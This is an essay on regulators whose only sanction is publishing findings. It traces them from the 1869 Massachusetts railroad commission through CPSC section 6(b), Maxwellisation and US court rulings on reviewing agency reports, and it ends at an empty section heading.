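# Regulators that can only publish: what courts allow and whether it works

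## Regulators that can only publish: definition and origins

A publication-only regulator is a body that sets or applies a standard and whose only sanction is to publish its findings about named parties. It can investigate a company and tell the public that it fell short, but it cannot fine the company, withdraw a licence, order a repair or close a site. Any further consequences for the company come from other people, such as customers who leave, investors who sell or politicians who start drafting a bill.

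Such bodies go by many names. HM Inspectorate of Prisons, in England and Wales, visits jails, including privately run ones, and publishes what it finds, but cannot order a governor to change anything. The US National Transportation Safety Board, an accident board, determines the probable cause of a crash and makes recommendations that airlines and government agencies may decline. An ombudsman takes up individual complaints. Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman can recommend that a department or hospital apologise or pay compensation, but cannot force them to do so. Some industries police themselves, as German newspapers do through the German Press Council, whose harshest measure is a public reprimand. Evaluators test products or safety claims, as the UK's AI Security Institute does with AI models.

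Many ordinary regulators publish the names of offenders and also fine them. In *Regulatory Shaming*, the legal scholar Sharon Yadin (2019) quotes a press release from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, about an aluminium manufacturer whose tenth inspection since 2011 had brought $1.9 million in penalties. If that company later improved, nobody could tell how much of the improvement was due to the publicity and how much to the penalties.

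A disclosure law is also different because it makes a company state facts about itself, such as the grams of trans fat in a serving, and leaves the reader to draw the conclusion. An official who ranked food makers by trans fat and condemned the worst would be passing judgement. The border is not always sharp. A US rule makes listed companies report the ratio of the chief executive's pay to the median employee's. Yadin counts this as shaming, but under the definition above it is a disclosure law, since no official reaches a finding about anyone.

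### The Massachusetts board of 1869

The American prototype is the Massachusetts Board of Railroad Commissioners. The person behind it was Charles Francis Adams Jr., a lawyer without clients and the grandson and great-grandson of presidents. The historian Thomas McCraw's *Adams and the Sunshine Commission* describes how Adams, after the Civil War, chose railroads as the largest field of the day and wrote about them to win a public post. In articles from 1867 on, he argued that railroads were natural monopolies, that public institutions had not kept up with them, and that the remedy was an expert, permanent and apolitical commission.

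The Massachusetts legislature had already created railroad boards in 1845 and 1864, each with narrow duties, and abolished each within about a year, according to SNAC's archival agency history, *Massachusetts. Board of Railroad Commissioners*. By 1869 the Boston Board of Trade and the manufacturers wanted some public control, but most railroad companies distrusted the idea. William Crafts, who reviewed the new board's first ten years for the trade paper Railroad Gazette in 1883, reports in *State Railroad Commissions* that the more prudent managers let the bill through because they expected something harsher if they killed it.

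The governor appointed three commissioners for staggered three-year terms, and the law barred anyone who worked for a railroad in the state or held its stock from serving. The first commissioners were James Converse, Edward Appleton and Adams. One legislator called them "a merchant, an engineer and a philosopher".

The board could at any time require companies to provide information on the condition, management and operation of their lines, copies of their leases and transport contracts, and their rates, including joint rates with connecting lines. Companies had to file annual returns in a form the board prescribed, and it could require them to correct defective ones. The board had to investigate every fatal accident. By 1882 it could also summon witnesses and take evidence on oath. If a director, or the owners of one-fiftieth of a company's stock, applied in writing, the board had to examine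 the company's books and publish the result in a Boston daily newspaper.

A recommendation often began with a complaint. A city's mayor and aldermen or a town's selectmen could bring one, and twenty voters could petition them to do so. Officials who refused had to write their reasons on the petition, and the petitioners could then take it to the board themselves. The commissioners heard both sides. If they upheld the complaint, they told the company in writing what it ought to change, such as a fare, a station or the number of cars, and reported the matter to the legislature in their next annual report. They could usually do nothing more. They could hand the facts to the attorney general only if a company had broken the law or its charter and persisted after written notice. Much of their work was never published because, according to Crafts, they settled many complaints by letter or in conversation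 with railroad officials.

### Why Adams preferred opinion to force

Adams at first doubted that publicity alone could regulate the railroads. In *The Railroad Problem*, Adams (1878) admits that the commissioners initially expected to lose respect because they lacked power. He calls the law clumsily drawn, although Crafts names him as its reputed author. Between 1871 and 1873 the board urged the state to take over the Fitchburg Railroad and run it in competition with the private lines, which suggests that the commissioners did not yet think publicity was enough. The legislature declined. By 1874 Adams was telling a lecture audience that intelligent public opinion was the best regulator available under American government. The next year he made the argument in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, in a speech listed in Stanford University's *Looking Backward*. The speech's title was a question about whether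 "force bills or public opinion" would solve the railroad problem sooner.

Adams's reasons were practical. A board that could not give orders had to persuade, so its members had to learn the business and publish arguments that would hold up with both railroad men and their critics. Adams compared the board to a lens that focused scattered public opinion on one point. The board often found for the companies, which helped it keep their confidence. He also thought the board needed to reach the owners, because in his experience local managers rarely knew when to yield and took interference as an insult. A public finding could bypass them.

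The economist Arthur Hadley (1885) gives a further reason in *Railroad Transportation*. He argues that a railroad may tell an outsider things it would keep from a judge who might one day use them against it, so railroads may be less candid with a regulator that gains the power to punish.

### What the board achieved

The fullest surviving example of the method is the commissioners' response to the Revere disaster of 1871, which killed thirty-one people and injured sixty or more on the Eastern Railroad. Massachusetts railroads then hardly used the telegraph, had no block system to keep two trains out of the same stretch of track, and had not tried brakes worked from the locomotive. The commissioners investigated, agreed on a new code of operating rules with the managers of some of the principal lines, and recommended it to every railroad in the state. They also pressed for better cars, brakes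 and signals. The Eastern changed its management and adopted all the improvements. Other companies doubted the improvements at first but later adopted many of them, and Crafts judged that they "probably" did so earlier than they would have without the board.

That "probably" matters because Crafts also says the accident taught managers how damages could drain a company's treasury. That lesson gave them a reason to buy brakes whatever a commission recommended.

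A dispute over freight rates gives clearer evidence, though of something narrower. The board urged the companies to charge less, and they replied that existing rates only just covered their operating expenses and fair dividends. The commissioners found that they could not test this, because each company kept its books in its own way and some entered permanent improvements as running costs. They asked the legislature for uniform accounts, and in 1876 a law let them prescribe and supervise a system. The companies' own accountants drafted it at the commissioners' invitation. The new system established how anyone could check the companies' claim, but not what a fair rate was.

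Sometimes persuasion failed. One company charged about twenty dollars extra on a carload of wheat for not hauling it the last hundred miles of a journey already paid for. When the board objected, Adams recalled, the company offered to haul the wheat past the customer's door to the end of the line and back, and to charge for both trips. In 1871 the commissioners suggested that the railroads revise their tariffs, and one general manager replied that he had not thought they seriously meant to advise experienced men about their duty.

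Crafts claims, without giving a count, that companies promptly followed almost every recommendation the board made on a complaint, either exactly or through an equivalent arrangement. The board's admirers were also close to it or to one another. Adams was judging his own work, Crafts was writing for the railroad trade, and Hadley cites both. An encyclopedia entry on Adams, *Adams Jr., Charles Francis (1835-1915)*, is less admiring and credits the commission with prestige but "little effective power".

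Even the admirers do not claim that publicity worked alone. Massachusetts had reserved the right to control its railroads when it granted their charters, so a company that ignored a well-argued report risked legislation. Crafts lists the lack of this right among the reasons commissions in other states disappointed. Hadley says that corporate owners had to keep the public in good humour or see their rights curtailed. On this evidence, the Massachusetts method combined publicity with the threat of legislation, so a modern body that copies only the publicity leaves out an essential part of the method.

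The state also gave the board powers beyond publicity. By 1882 the board could revise the rates for carrying milk and regulate street-railway fares within limits, and no new line could open until the board had certified it. These powers do not quite fit Adams's claim that the legislature kept adding to the board's powers, but only to investigate and report. According to SNAC, the legislature made the board's approval a condition of railroad leases, sales and mergers in 1906. In 1911 it strengthened the board's powers to adjust rates and to bring about changes in equipment and service. In 1913 it added telephone and telegraph companies and renamed the board the Public Service Commission. This chronology does not prove that publicity had failed, but the legislators who had watched the board longest decided that they wanted it to have more power.

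### The western commissions

Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin had taken the opposite course. Farmers there could reach a market only by rail. Where only one line served them, the railroad charged what it pleased, while shippers at points with two competing lines paid very little. The farmers organised through local lodges called Granges and won laws regulating rates. Illinois set maximum rates in 1871. A judge held the law unconstitutional and lost his seat at the next election, and in 1873 the state passed another law that required reasonable rates and directed a commission to set them. Iowa and Minnesota soon followed. Wisconsin's Potter Law of 1874 set the rates in the statute itself.

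According to the Railroad Gazette's 1883 summary of Missouri's code, the state's commissioners had far more power than those in Massachusetts. Their decisions on rates bound the companies, which faced penalties for charging more. If a company ignored a safety order and passengers died or were injured as a result, its superintendent and the train's engineer and conductor each faced two to ten years in prison.

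Adams wrote that the western commission "represented the constable". He thought its members were there to prosecute, and that few stayed long enough to learn the subject. By his count, Illinois changed its whole board three times in under six years, while Massachusetts replaced two members in nine. Hadley reports that in the Potter Law's second year no Wisconsin railroad paid a dividend and only four paid the interest on their bonds. Construction stopped, and the legislature repealed the law after two years. The law was not the only cause of these troubles, because these years also followed the crash of 1873, and railroads across the country had built more track than their traffic could support.

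Adams did not see this as a victory for persuasion. He thought a board like his probably could not have done the work in the West between 1870 and 1875, because neither side would have listened to it. Western railroad officials were then openly saying that they intended to ignore the new laws. They changed their tone only after the courts had upheld the states' power over railroads, which the Supreme Court settled in 1877. Adams even called the Granger movement necessary.

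In 1878 Iowa replaced its railroad rate law with a commission modeled on Massachusetts's. Hadley found the Iowa commission's success in some respects more remarkable, because the state was more recently settled and its railroads had absentee owners. But the railroads that Iowa's commissioners advised had already fought the state and lost. When the legislature later expanded the commission's powers, the commissioners themselves called the change a dangerous experiment.

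### From the Bureau of Corporations to "regulatory shaming"

The idea reached the federal government in 1903, when Congress created the Bureau of Corporations. The Bureau could compel companies in interstate commerce, other than railroads, to produce documents and witnesses. It reported to the president, who decided what to release, and it could not punish anyone. In 1906 it exposed the secret freight rates that favoured Standard Oil. The Justice Department sued the company that November, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the order that broke it up. In that case, publicity led to a prosecution rather than replacing one. In 1915 the new Federal Trade Commission, which could issue orders, absorbed the Bureau.

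Louis Brandeis, the Boston lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, gave the cause its slogan in 1913, when he wrote that sunlight "is said to be the best of disinfectants". He was proposing a law that would require bankers who sold securities to tell buyers what commission they took, much as food makers had to label their ingredients, though people quote the line in support of every kind of official exposure. He also did not think that publicity had dealt with the railroads. His essay on the New Haven company, in the University of Louisville's *The New Haven*, describes a business with an effective interest in nearly all the railroads of five New England states, including Massachusetts, and its original title calls the company "an unregulated monopoly".

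Yadin gave the practice its modern name, regulatory shaming, which she defines as an agency's publication of negative information about a private company to serve a public goal. In her account, shaming requires all three of the following steps: the agency reaches the right audience, that audience agrees that the conduct was wrong, and enough of its members act to harm the company and make it change. They might boycott the company, sell its shares, quit their jobs there or refuse to deal with it. Shaming fails, for example, when an agency tells a factory's employees about a problem that only environmental groups care about.

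Yadin makes an economic, a democratic and a liberal case for the practice. The economic case is that it is quicker, simpler and cheaper than other enforcement, and the democratic case is that it gives citizens a part in regulation. The liberal case is that it avoids the main objection to shaming individuals, made by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and others, that shaming injures human dignity. Because a corporation has no feelings to hurt, Yadin regards publicity as a soft and proportionate tool compared with prosecution.

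The last argument is the weakest. The method works only if the company loses something, and that loss can hurt its employees, who do have feelings and jobs. The law also sets no limit on losses from a boycott, as it does for fines.

The economic argument also applies poorly to regulators that can only publish. It rests partly on the "enforcement pyramid", the idea that a regulator should start with gentle measures and move to harsher ones if those fail. A publication-only regulator has no harsher measures to use, unlike Yadin's leading examples, OSHA, the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Her article argues for using publicity but does not measure its results. When she wrote it, OSHA was retreating from publicity by repealing a 2016 rule meant to put employers' injury records online, while the Food and Drug Administration had begun to list drug makers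 that withheld samples from generic competitors.

### Courts and reputations

A company that expects a damaging report can ask a court for an interim injunction, a temporary order forbidding publication until the judge has decided the case. It may also seek judicial review, in which the judge examines whether a public body had the power to act, followed the required procedure and reasoned rationally. The judge does not decide whether the body reached the best conclusion, so a finding can stand even if it is harsh or another expert would dispute it. A regulator's power to publish can itself be disputed. Yadin notes that neither OSHA nor the Food and Drug Administration has clear statutory authority for the online notices and press releases she describes. Timing also matters, because if a court strikes down a report a year after its release, people will already have read it.

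Companies go to court over reputational sanctions, the losses that customers, investors, staff, partners or politicians impose when they react to a published finding. No official orders these losses, and the company's legal rights and duties may be unchanged, which makes the harm awkward to challenge in court. The sanctions are also uneven. A Massachusetts farmer with only one railroad within reach could not take his milk elsewhere, however damning the board's report, so the pressure on that railroad had to come from its owners and the legislature.

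That leaves the questions of whether courts can restrain a body that only publishes, and whether publication changes what companies do, particularly when their customers cannot leave and no legislature is ready to act on the report.

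## Gathering evidence and checking a finding before release

Before releasing a report, a regulator collects evidence, decides what it proves and hears the company's answer. These steps are important because a judge reviews how the regulator reached its finding, and because the report can have an effect only if readers trust it.

### Compulsion, reporting duties and consent

A body that cannot punish may still be able to demand evidence, as the Massachusetts railroad commissioners could. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena people and records, and Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman can compel testimony and documents much as a High Court judge can. These powers let investigators choose what to examine, but they still have to know what to ask for, and a company that resists can keep them in court for months before handing anything over.

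Legislators can instead require companies to report problems. Under section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company that learns of a potentially dangerous defect in its product must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator of toys, power tools and thousands of other household goods. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes the Commission as tiny by federal standards and dependent on these reports. But the company learns of the defect first and may keep quiet, so the duty has little force unless prosecutors enforce it. The CPSC's review of its year (2026) lists a guilty plea to criminal charges for failing to report portable air conditioners linked to more than 40 fires and a death.

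A body with neither power needs the company's consent, and the company can attach conditions. It may hand over documents but refuse interviews, choose which site or product the inspectors see, or insist on approving the text before release. It can also end the arrangement. AI companies negotiate similar terms in their access agreements with outside evaluators. Unless the report sets out the terms and lists what the company refused, readers cannot tell whether the inspectors found no problems because there were none or because the company limited what they saw. Inspection by consent may still produce franker evidence because, as Hadley argued about railroads, a company tells more to someone who cannot punish it.

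A company that influences an inquiry does not always determine its result. *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies*, law professor Ernest Gellhorn's 1973 study of how US agencies used publicity, describes the Surgeon General's committee on smoking, formed in 1962. The tobacco industry suggested members, could in practice veto some appointments, and supplied studies that favoured its case. The committee still concluded in 1964 that smoking endangered public health, and cigarette sales slumped. But the committee ran no experiments of its own and relied on thousands of existing articles, which a regulator cannot do when the company holds all the evidence.

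Access is also less useful if the company keeps poor records. In July 1971 a New York man died of botulism after eating Bon Vivant vichyssoise, a cold potato soup. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recalled the 6,444 cans in the batch, then everything the company made. FDA inspectors had found a faulty can sealer, a cooker that undercooked, many defective cans across the company's product range, and records too unreliable to show which products the faulty machines had handled. Bon Vivant filed for bankruptcy within a month. Only five cans, all from the original batch, proved to contain the toxin.

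That August, Campbell found the same toxin in a test can of its soup and told the FDA. Campbell's equipment worked and its records were sound, so the agency could limit the recall to certain products. The recall cost Campbell $5 million but did little harm to its reputation, which Gellhorn attributes largely to the FDA's public praise for the company's cooperation.

### Section 6(b)

A regulator that has the evidence may not be free to release it. The CPSC can order recalls and seek fines as well as publish, but section 6(b) of its founding Act restricts only what it tells the public. The section is therefore a good example of how far a legislature can regulate official speech.

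The restriction applies when the public could readily work out who made the product. According to the text of the Act compiled by the CPSC, the Commission must, where practicable, send the manufacturer a summary at least 15 days before release and give it a reasonable chance to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that releasing it is fair in the circumstances and serves the purposes of the Act. If the manufacturer asks, its comments must appear with the disclosure.

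If a manufacturer claims that a document is inaccurate and the Commission disagrees, the Commission must give at least five days' further notice before releasing it. The manufacturer can use that time to ask a federal court for an injunction, which the court may grant if the Commission failed to take the reasonable steps. When public safety requires it, the Commission can ask the court to rule within 30 days. If the Commission later finds that it published something inaccurate or misleading, it must publish a retraction in an equivalent manner.

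Companies' reports about their own products get more protection. The Commission must keep a section 15 report secret unless it has issued a complaint, accepted a settlement, obtained the company's agreement or published a finding that public health and safety requires disclosure. This duty also lapses if the Commission has reasonable cause to believe that the product breaks a safety rule. Promising secrecy is another way to get the candour that Hadley sought through a regulator's lack of power.

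Section 6(a) covers trade secrets separately and refers to the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute. A federal employee who discloses confidential business information without legal authority can lose the job and go to prison for up to a year. Congressional committees can still obtain the material from the CPSC, so the legislators who could change the law can see evidence withheld from customers, and in Massachusetts legislators mattered more than customers.

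The notice period was originally 30 days, but Congress cut it to 15 in 2008 and widened the exceptions. According to the CPSC's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the restrictions also apply to documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act. The CPSC therefore has to follow the same procedure for a journalist's request as for a press release.

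### The cranberry warning

Gellhorn thought Congress should extend the principles of section 6(b) to every federal agency. He had interviewed officials and the companies they had named, read press releases and watched news conferences, and found that most agencies had never considered when to issue damaging publicity or what to include in it.

His most expensive example began on 9 November 1959, when Arthur Flemming, the secretary of health, education and welfare, told reporters that cranberries from Washington and Oregon might contain aminotriazole, a weedkiller that had caused cancer in rats. Flemming had no evidence against berries from other states but would not call them safe, and he said he would not eat cranberries that Thanksgiving. Almost the whole crop went unsold. The FDA and approved laboratories then cleared 33.6 million pounds of berries, and the FDA seized just over 300,000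 pounds as contaminated, about 1% of the combined total. The industry ended the year with $21.5 million of surplus fruit, and the government later paid growers about $8.5 million.

Some berries did contain the weedkiller, so the warning was not false, but it was far too broad. Gellhorn argues that seizures or injunctions would have been better because the growers were already cooperating. He also relies on a claim by the scientist who ran the rat experiments that a person would have to eat 15,000 pounds of contaminated berries a day for years to suffer any ill effect. That estimate deserves some caution because the scientist worked for American Cyanamid, which sold the weedkiller.

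Gellhorn proposed that before naming anyone, an agency should ask whether it has legal authority to do so, whether the public needs the information, whether a less harmful measure would work, how reliable the evidence is, and how much undeserved damage might follow. He acknowledged that his FDA examples were selective. The study shows what can go wrong, but it doesn't give an error rate for official warnings in general.

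### Recommendation 73-1

Gellhorn had written the study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. In June 1973 ACUS adopted Recommendation 73-1, *Adverse Agency Publicity*. Under it, each agency should publish rules on publicity, keep its statements factual and avoid disparaging language. An agency should publicise an investigation of a named company only in limited circumstances, such as a significant risk to public health. If letting the company stop the disputed practice would avert the harm, the agency should do that instead. If its statement rests on untested allegations, the agency should say so prominently and, where practicable, give the company time to prepare a response. It should issue any retraction in the same way as the original statement.

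Antonin Scalia, then the Conference's chairman, asked agencies what they would do about it. The CPSC (1973) answered that it was drafting publicity rules and would follow section 6(b) in the meantime. It issued its final rule on that section ten years later, in December 1983.

In *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era* (2011), the law professor Nathan Cortez reviewed how agencies had responded to the recommendation and found that some had adopted standards but most had not. He names the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission among those that had. A draft recommendation from ACUS, *Agency Information Dissemination in the Internet Era* (2015), adds that some agencies without formal rules had adopted informal internal policies. The Conference could not compel agencies to follow its advice, which asked them to limit a tool that was cheap, quick and almost free of court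 supervision.

### Proof, reply and correction

Neither section 6(b) nor Recommendation 73-1 states how sure an agency must be of a finding. "Reasonable steps" and "reasonable precautions" describe the effort it should make, not whether the finding must be more likely than not or merely plausible. The lack of a standard matters when officials want to make an impression. In September 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it had asked the Justice Department to act against 35 industrial polluters, and its general counsel suggested that criminal suits would follow in many or perhaps all of the cases. According to Gellhorn, the agency had little evidence for most of its charges. The Justice Department took no action in 30 cases and brought criminal charges in three.

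The right standard may also vary with the danger. In October 1971 the FDA warned the public about a Stokely-Van Camp brand of green beans after a report that a Marine captain and his son had botulism. Only the son had tested positive, and his result was a false positive caused by antibiotics he had taken for a cold. The agency withdrew the warning three days later, and the company claimed that the mistake had cost it millions of dollars. Charles Edwards, the head of the FDA, defended the decision, arguing that with a disease like botulism an agency must sometimes act before the science is complete. That rule is reasonable for poisoned food, but it would not justify a hasty report on a company's complaints procedure.

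A right of reply lets a company correct facts while the regulator can still change the text. The Cost of Living Council, which ran President Nixon's wage and price controls, gave companies no such chance in 1971. It had no authority over dividends, so it sent telegrams to six companies that had apparently raised theirs and told them it would release the text to the press that afternoon. Two of the six had not declared an increase. The treasury secretary admitted the error, but Gellhorn notes that the admission got less publicity than the telegrams.

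Publishing the company's response beside the finding is a partial remedy, because readers see both at once. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does something similar in its online database of complaints about banks and lenders. According to the ACUS draft, the Bureau first confirms that the complainant was a customer, then passes the complaint to the company, which can choose from a set of standard responses. The database also carries a warning that the Bureau has not verified every allegation.

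Corrections are harder to obtain for some kinds of publicity than for others. Federal information-quality guidelines let people ask agencies to correct what they disseminate. The guidelines exempt press releases, but some agencies have narrowed the exemption. In 2024 the legal group NCLA used section 6(b) to seek a retraction from the CPSC for a company called Dreamland (NCLA 2024).

These rules deal with false statements and do little about accurate ones that are out of date. An accurate finding can stay at the top of search results years after the company fixed the fault. Section 6(b) requires the CPSC to announce the dropping of a case as prominently as it announced the start, but sets no deadline for removing a true entry. Recommendation 73-1, written when agencies relied on press releases, sets none either. A regulator that keeps an online register could mark faults as resolved and delete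 entries after a stated period, though deletion would also hide repeat offenders.

### Maxwellisation

The British practice of showing people criticism of them before publication is called Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell. In 1971 government inspectors reported that Maxwell could not be relied on to run a publicly quoted company. He sued, arguing that they should have put their criticisms to him first, and lost in the Court of Appeal. Investigators nevertheless began sending people the relevant draft passages and considering their replies before finishing a report. For statutory inquiries, rules made in 2006 forbid significant criticism of anyone who has not received a warning letter and a reasonable opportunity to respond.

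The process can take a long time. A reply may contain new evidence that requires a new draft, which may include criticism that its target has not seen. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into the Iraq war began in 2009 and did not report until 2016. Disputes over classified documents also contributed to the delay, but Maxwellisation drew much of the public anger. Chilcot replied in 2015 that the responses had led the inquiry to government documents it had never received, some of which raised new issues. Maxwellisation also delayed the regulators' report on HBOS, a British bank that had needed rescue in 2008. That report appeared in November 2015.

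Section 6(b) limits delay by setting periods in days. Maxwellisation has no standard deadline, so people who expect criticism can gain time by sending long replies.

### Urgent warnings

Even 15 days may be too long if a product is killing people. In *Delay and Secrecy*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Remington Gregg (2019) calls for repealing section 6(b) and quotes a CPSC commissioner who said that people die because of it. Gregg's main example is the Rock 'n Play, a Fisher-Price baby sleeper. The Commission knew of at least 19 deaths connected with it but issued a general warning about inclined sleepers that named no product. Gregg thinks this was probably because of section 6(b). Parents learned the name only because Commission staff had mistakenly sent unredacted data to the magazine Consumer Reports. The Commission and Fisher-Price identified the sleeper the day before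 the magazine's article appeared, and Fisher-Price recalled it four days after publication.

The Act lets the Commission publish over a company's objection, and the company has to sue to stop it. This does not support Gregg's claim that companies have an effective veto, which the Commission must go to court to overcome. The burden on staff is better documented. In a 2017 report that Gregg cites, the Commission's information office complained that staff had to answer extensive objections from manufacturers, and that companies could demand fresh notice each time the Commission released the same information. A small agency may well issue a vague warning to avoid a dispute, even one it would probably win.

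Defenders of the section point to its emergency exception. Peter Feldman (2023) says in *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman* that the Commission can publish in as little as 24 hours if it finds that public health and safety require it. By his count, it issued 25 warnings without company agreement in two years, compared with few or none between 2013 and 2016. In January 2026 the CPSC, with Feldman as acting chairman, reported a record number of such warnings. The exception was available throughout, so the commissioners' reluctance to use it explains much of the earlier lack of warnings. The counts do not show how long the Commission held its evidence before each warning, and some may still have come late.

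Neither side has persuaded Congress or the Commission to settle the matter. The Consumer Federation of America (2023) supported a bill to repeal section 6(b). Its sponsors had first introduced the bill in 2021, after reports that the exercise-equipment maker Peloton had obstructed an investigation into injuries and a child's death. In August 2025 the CPSC abandoned an eleven-year-old proposal to revise its rule and said it did not regard the section as a bar to disclosure. Manufacturers now want more checks on the fast route. According to the trade newsletter Product Safety Letter (2026), the National Association of Manufacturers told the Commission in August 2026 that the agency should have a procedure for determining that a hazard exists before it issues a warning on its own.

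## Why United States courts rarely stop or review a published finding

A company that thinks a federal report is wrong can sue the agency, but the judge will usually dismiss the case without deciding whether the report is accurate. Federal courts mostly review decisions that change somebody's legal position, and a report that only damages a reputation does not do that.

### Final agency action

Most suits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which lets people harmed by an agency ask a court to set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions. Unless another statute provides for review, the decision must be a "final agency action". The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains that agency action means a rule, order, licence, sanction or grant of relief, the equivalent or denial of one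 of these, or a failure to act. Some courts have held that press releases and other publications are none of these. The APA also does not cover Congress or, it appears, agencies within the legislative branch, so a company probably could not use it against an evaluator that worked for Congress.

In Bennett v. Spear (1997), the Supreme Court set out the modern test for whether an agency's action is final. The action must complete the agency's decision-making, so it cannot be tentative. It must also determine rights or obligations, or have legal consequences.

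In that case the Fish and Wildlife Service had told the Bureau of Reclamation that an irrigation project threatened two endangered fish species, and had advised it to keep more water in the reservoirs. Ranchers and irrigation districts sued because they stood to lose water. The government replied that the Service had only given advice. But the advice came with legal permission to harm some of the fish if the Bureau kept to the Service's conditions, and officials who ignored it risked penalties under the Endangered Species Act. The Court therefore held that the advice was final. Courts can review a document that changes what someone may lawfully do, even if the agency calls it advice.

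Most published reports satisfy the first half of the test. An agency's promise to reconsider a report if new evidence appears does not by itself change this, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that a decision can be final even if the agency may later revise it. Companies usually lose on the second half because they cannot identify a legal consequence of the report.

### From the Blue Book to the infomercial king

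In *Hearst Radio, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1948), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many suits against agencies, dismissed a challenge to a published report even though it called a comparison in the report unjustifiable. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, had published the report, known as the Blue Book, in 1946 and criticised the Baltimore radio station WBAL in it. The FCC had compared a previous owner's 1927 description of the station, written while seeking a better channel, with the new owner's programme logs for one week in 1944. The judges agreed that the new owner's complaint, if true, described libel. They dismissed the case because publishing a report was not a rule, order, sanction or anything else on the Administrative Procedure Act's list of agency actions.

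On that reading, an agency could knowingly publish a falsehood and no court could review it under the APA. In 1983 the same court suggested that the rule might no longer hold where an agency's statements were admittedly false, but it did not have to decide because the company had sued too late.

The court went further in *Industrial Safety Equipment Association, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and a federal research institute had published a guide to working with asbestos. The agencies recommended two of the thirteen types of respirator that federal rules allowed and advised against the other eleven, even though the institute still had to certify them. The manufacturers argued that this effectively cancelled their certificates. The court disagreed, saying that the certificates were still valid and that any lost sales would result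 from the choices of customers and workers.

But the judges also rejected the EPA's argument that courts can review only legally binding publications. They wrote that publicity might count as a sanction if an agency meant it to punish a company, especially if it was false or unauthorised. The manufacturers had not shown that the EPA meant to punish them, or that the publicity was false or unauthorised.

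Few companies have benefited from this exception. ACUS's *Appendix C* lists 30 federal cases connected with agency publicity, decided between 1974 and 2012, but none that ended with a lasting order to withdraw or retract a statement. Some companies got past the first stage. In 1976 a Delaware judge found that the CPSC's warnings about aluminium wiring were final agency action and let Kaiser Aluminum continue its suit, though he refused a preliminary order against the agency.

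The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three nearby states, was stricter in Flue-Cured Tobacco v. EPA (2002). The EPA had reported that second-hand smoke caused lung cancer that killed about 3,000 non-smokers a year. In 1998 tobacco companies persuaded a judge in North Carolina to annul much of the report, but the Fourth Circuit reversed the ruling. It noted that the statute under which the EPA wrote the report forbade the agency to regulate, and that the report had no direct legal consequences. It also feared many lawsuits over controversial research and thought critics should take their objections to politicians. Under this reasoning, a regulator's lack of any power beyond publishing protects its reports in court.

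Trudeau v. FTC (2006) shows that a judge may still read the disputed text. Kevin Trudeau, who sold products through infomercials, had settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The agency's press release about the settlement quoted an official who implied that Trudeau was a "habitual false advertiser". The release was the top Google result for his name. Trudeau said it was misleading and that the FTC was punishing him for criticising the agency.

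The trial judge held that the court had no jurisdiction and added that no court had ever found agency publicity reviewable, which overlooked Kaiser's case. The D.C. Circuit held that the court did have jurisdiction, but that Trudeau had no valid claim. It noted that it had never treated a press release of this kind as final agency action. It also compared the release with the settlement on each of his objections and concluded that it would not mislead any reasonable reader. It said Trudeau had no right to "take a red pencil" to the agency's wording. The court therefore checked the release's accuracy to a limited extent, but did not rule on whether the FTC had been fair.

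### Practical and legal consequences

The clearest account of the difference between practical and legal consequences is in the D.C. Circuit's *Joshi v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2015). In April 2006 a small plane crashed near an Indiana airport, killing the pilot, Georgina Joshi, and four passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that her actions had probably caused the crash. Her father, Yatish Joshi, hired engineers, who concluded that a second aircraft had probably forced her to swerve. The Board judged their methods flawed and refused to change its report.

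Joshi asked the court to review the report and the refusal, citing harm to reputation, financial loss and distress. The judges accepted that he might have suffered all of these but called them practical consequences. The Board's reports did not determine anyone's rights, and Congress had barred their use in civil suits for damages. The case arose under an aviation statute that allows appeals only from the Board's "final orders", but the judges applied essentially the same test as in Bennett.

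Joshi pointed out that the court did review hazard findings by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA decides whether a proposed mast or building near an airport would endanger aircraft. Its finding is technically only advice, but the FAA intends it to affect whether the structure goes up, and other agencies use it. For example, the Federal Communications Commission considers it before giving a broadcaster a construction permit. The finding therefore has legal significance in another official's decision, unlike the NTSB's view of why a plane crashed.

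This distinction does not depend on the size of the loss. In 1975 a Texas judge acknowledged that an official warning against a product could be an "economic death knell" for its maker, but still held that a CPSC warning about a welding device was not final. The distinction gives judges a workable limit. Almost any official safety statement costs somebody money, so if lost sales were enough, companies could sue over almost all of them. But the distinction also leaves even the worst-hit company without a remedy when the agency is wrong.

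A company cannot avoid the rule by suing before the finding is published. After a news helicopter crashed in Seattle in March 2014 and killed two people, the NTSB published a factual report in September 2015. The operator, Helicopters, Inc., said the report omitted important information. It asked a court to make the Board rescind the report and withhold its finding on probable cause until the Board had dealt with the errors.

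In *Helicopters, Inc. v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2015), the company told the Seventh Circuit that it was challenging only the decision to publish the report, not the contents. The court replied that it could not decide whether the Board should withhold an inaccurate report without deciding whether the report was inaccurate. Commercial and reputational harm did not make the report reviewable, for the reason given in *Joshi*. The factual report was also only an interim step, and the company could only guess what the final report would contain. The court dismissed the case six weeks after the factual report appeared.

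Even a company with a reviewable claim has trouble getting an interim injunction, because the judge weighs the company's losses against the risk to the public. In 1980 the drug maker Premo sought a temporary order against the FDA, which was issuing press releases about Premo's product and threatening a recall. According to ACUS, the judge held that even a small risk of injury or death to patients outweighed the harm to the company.

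### The baby carrier

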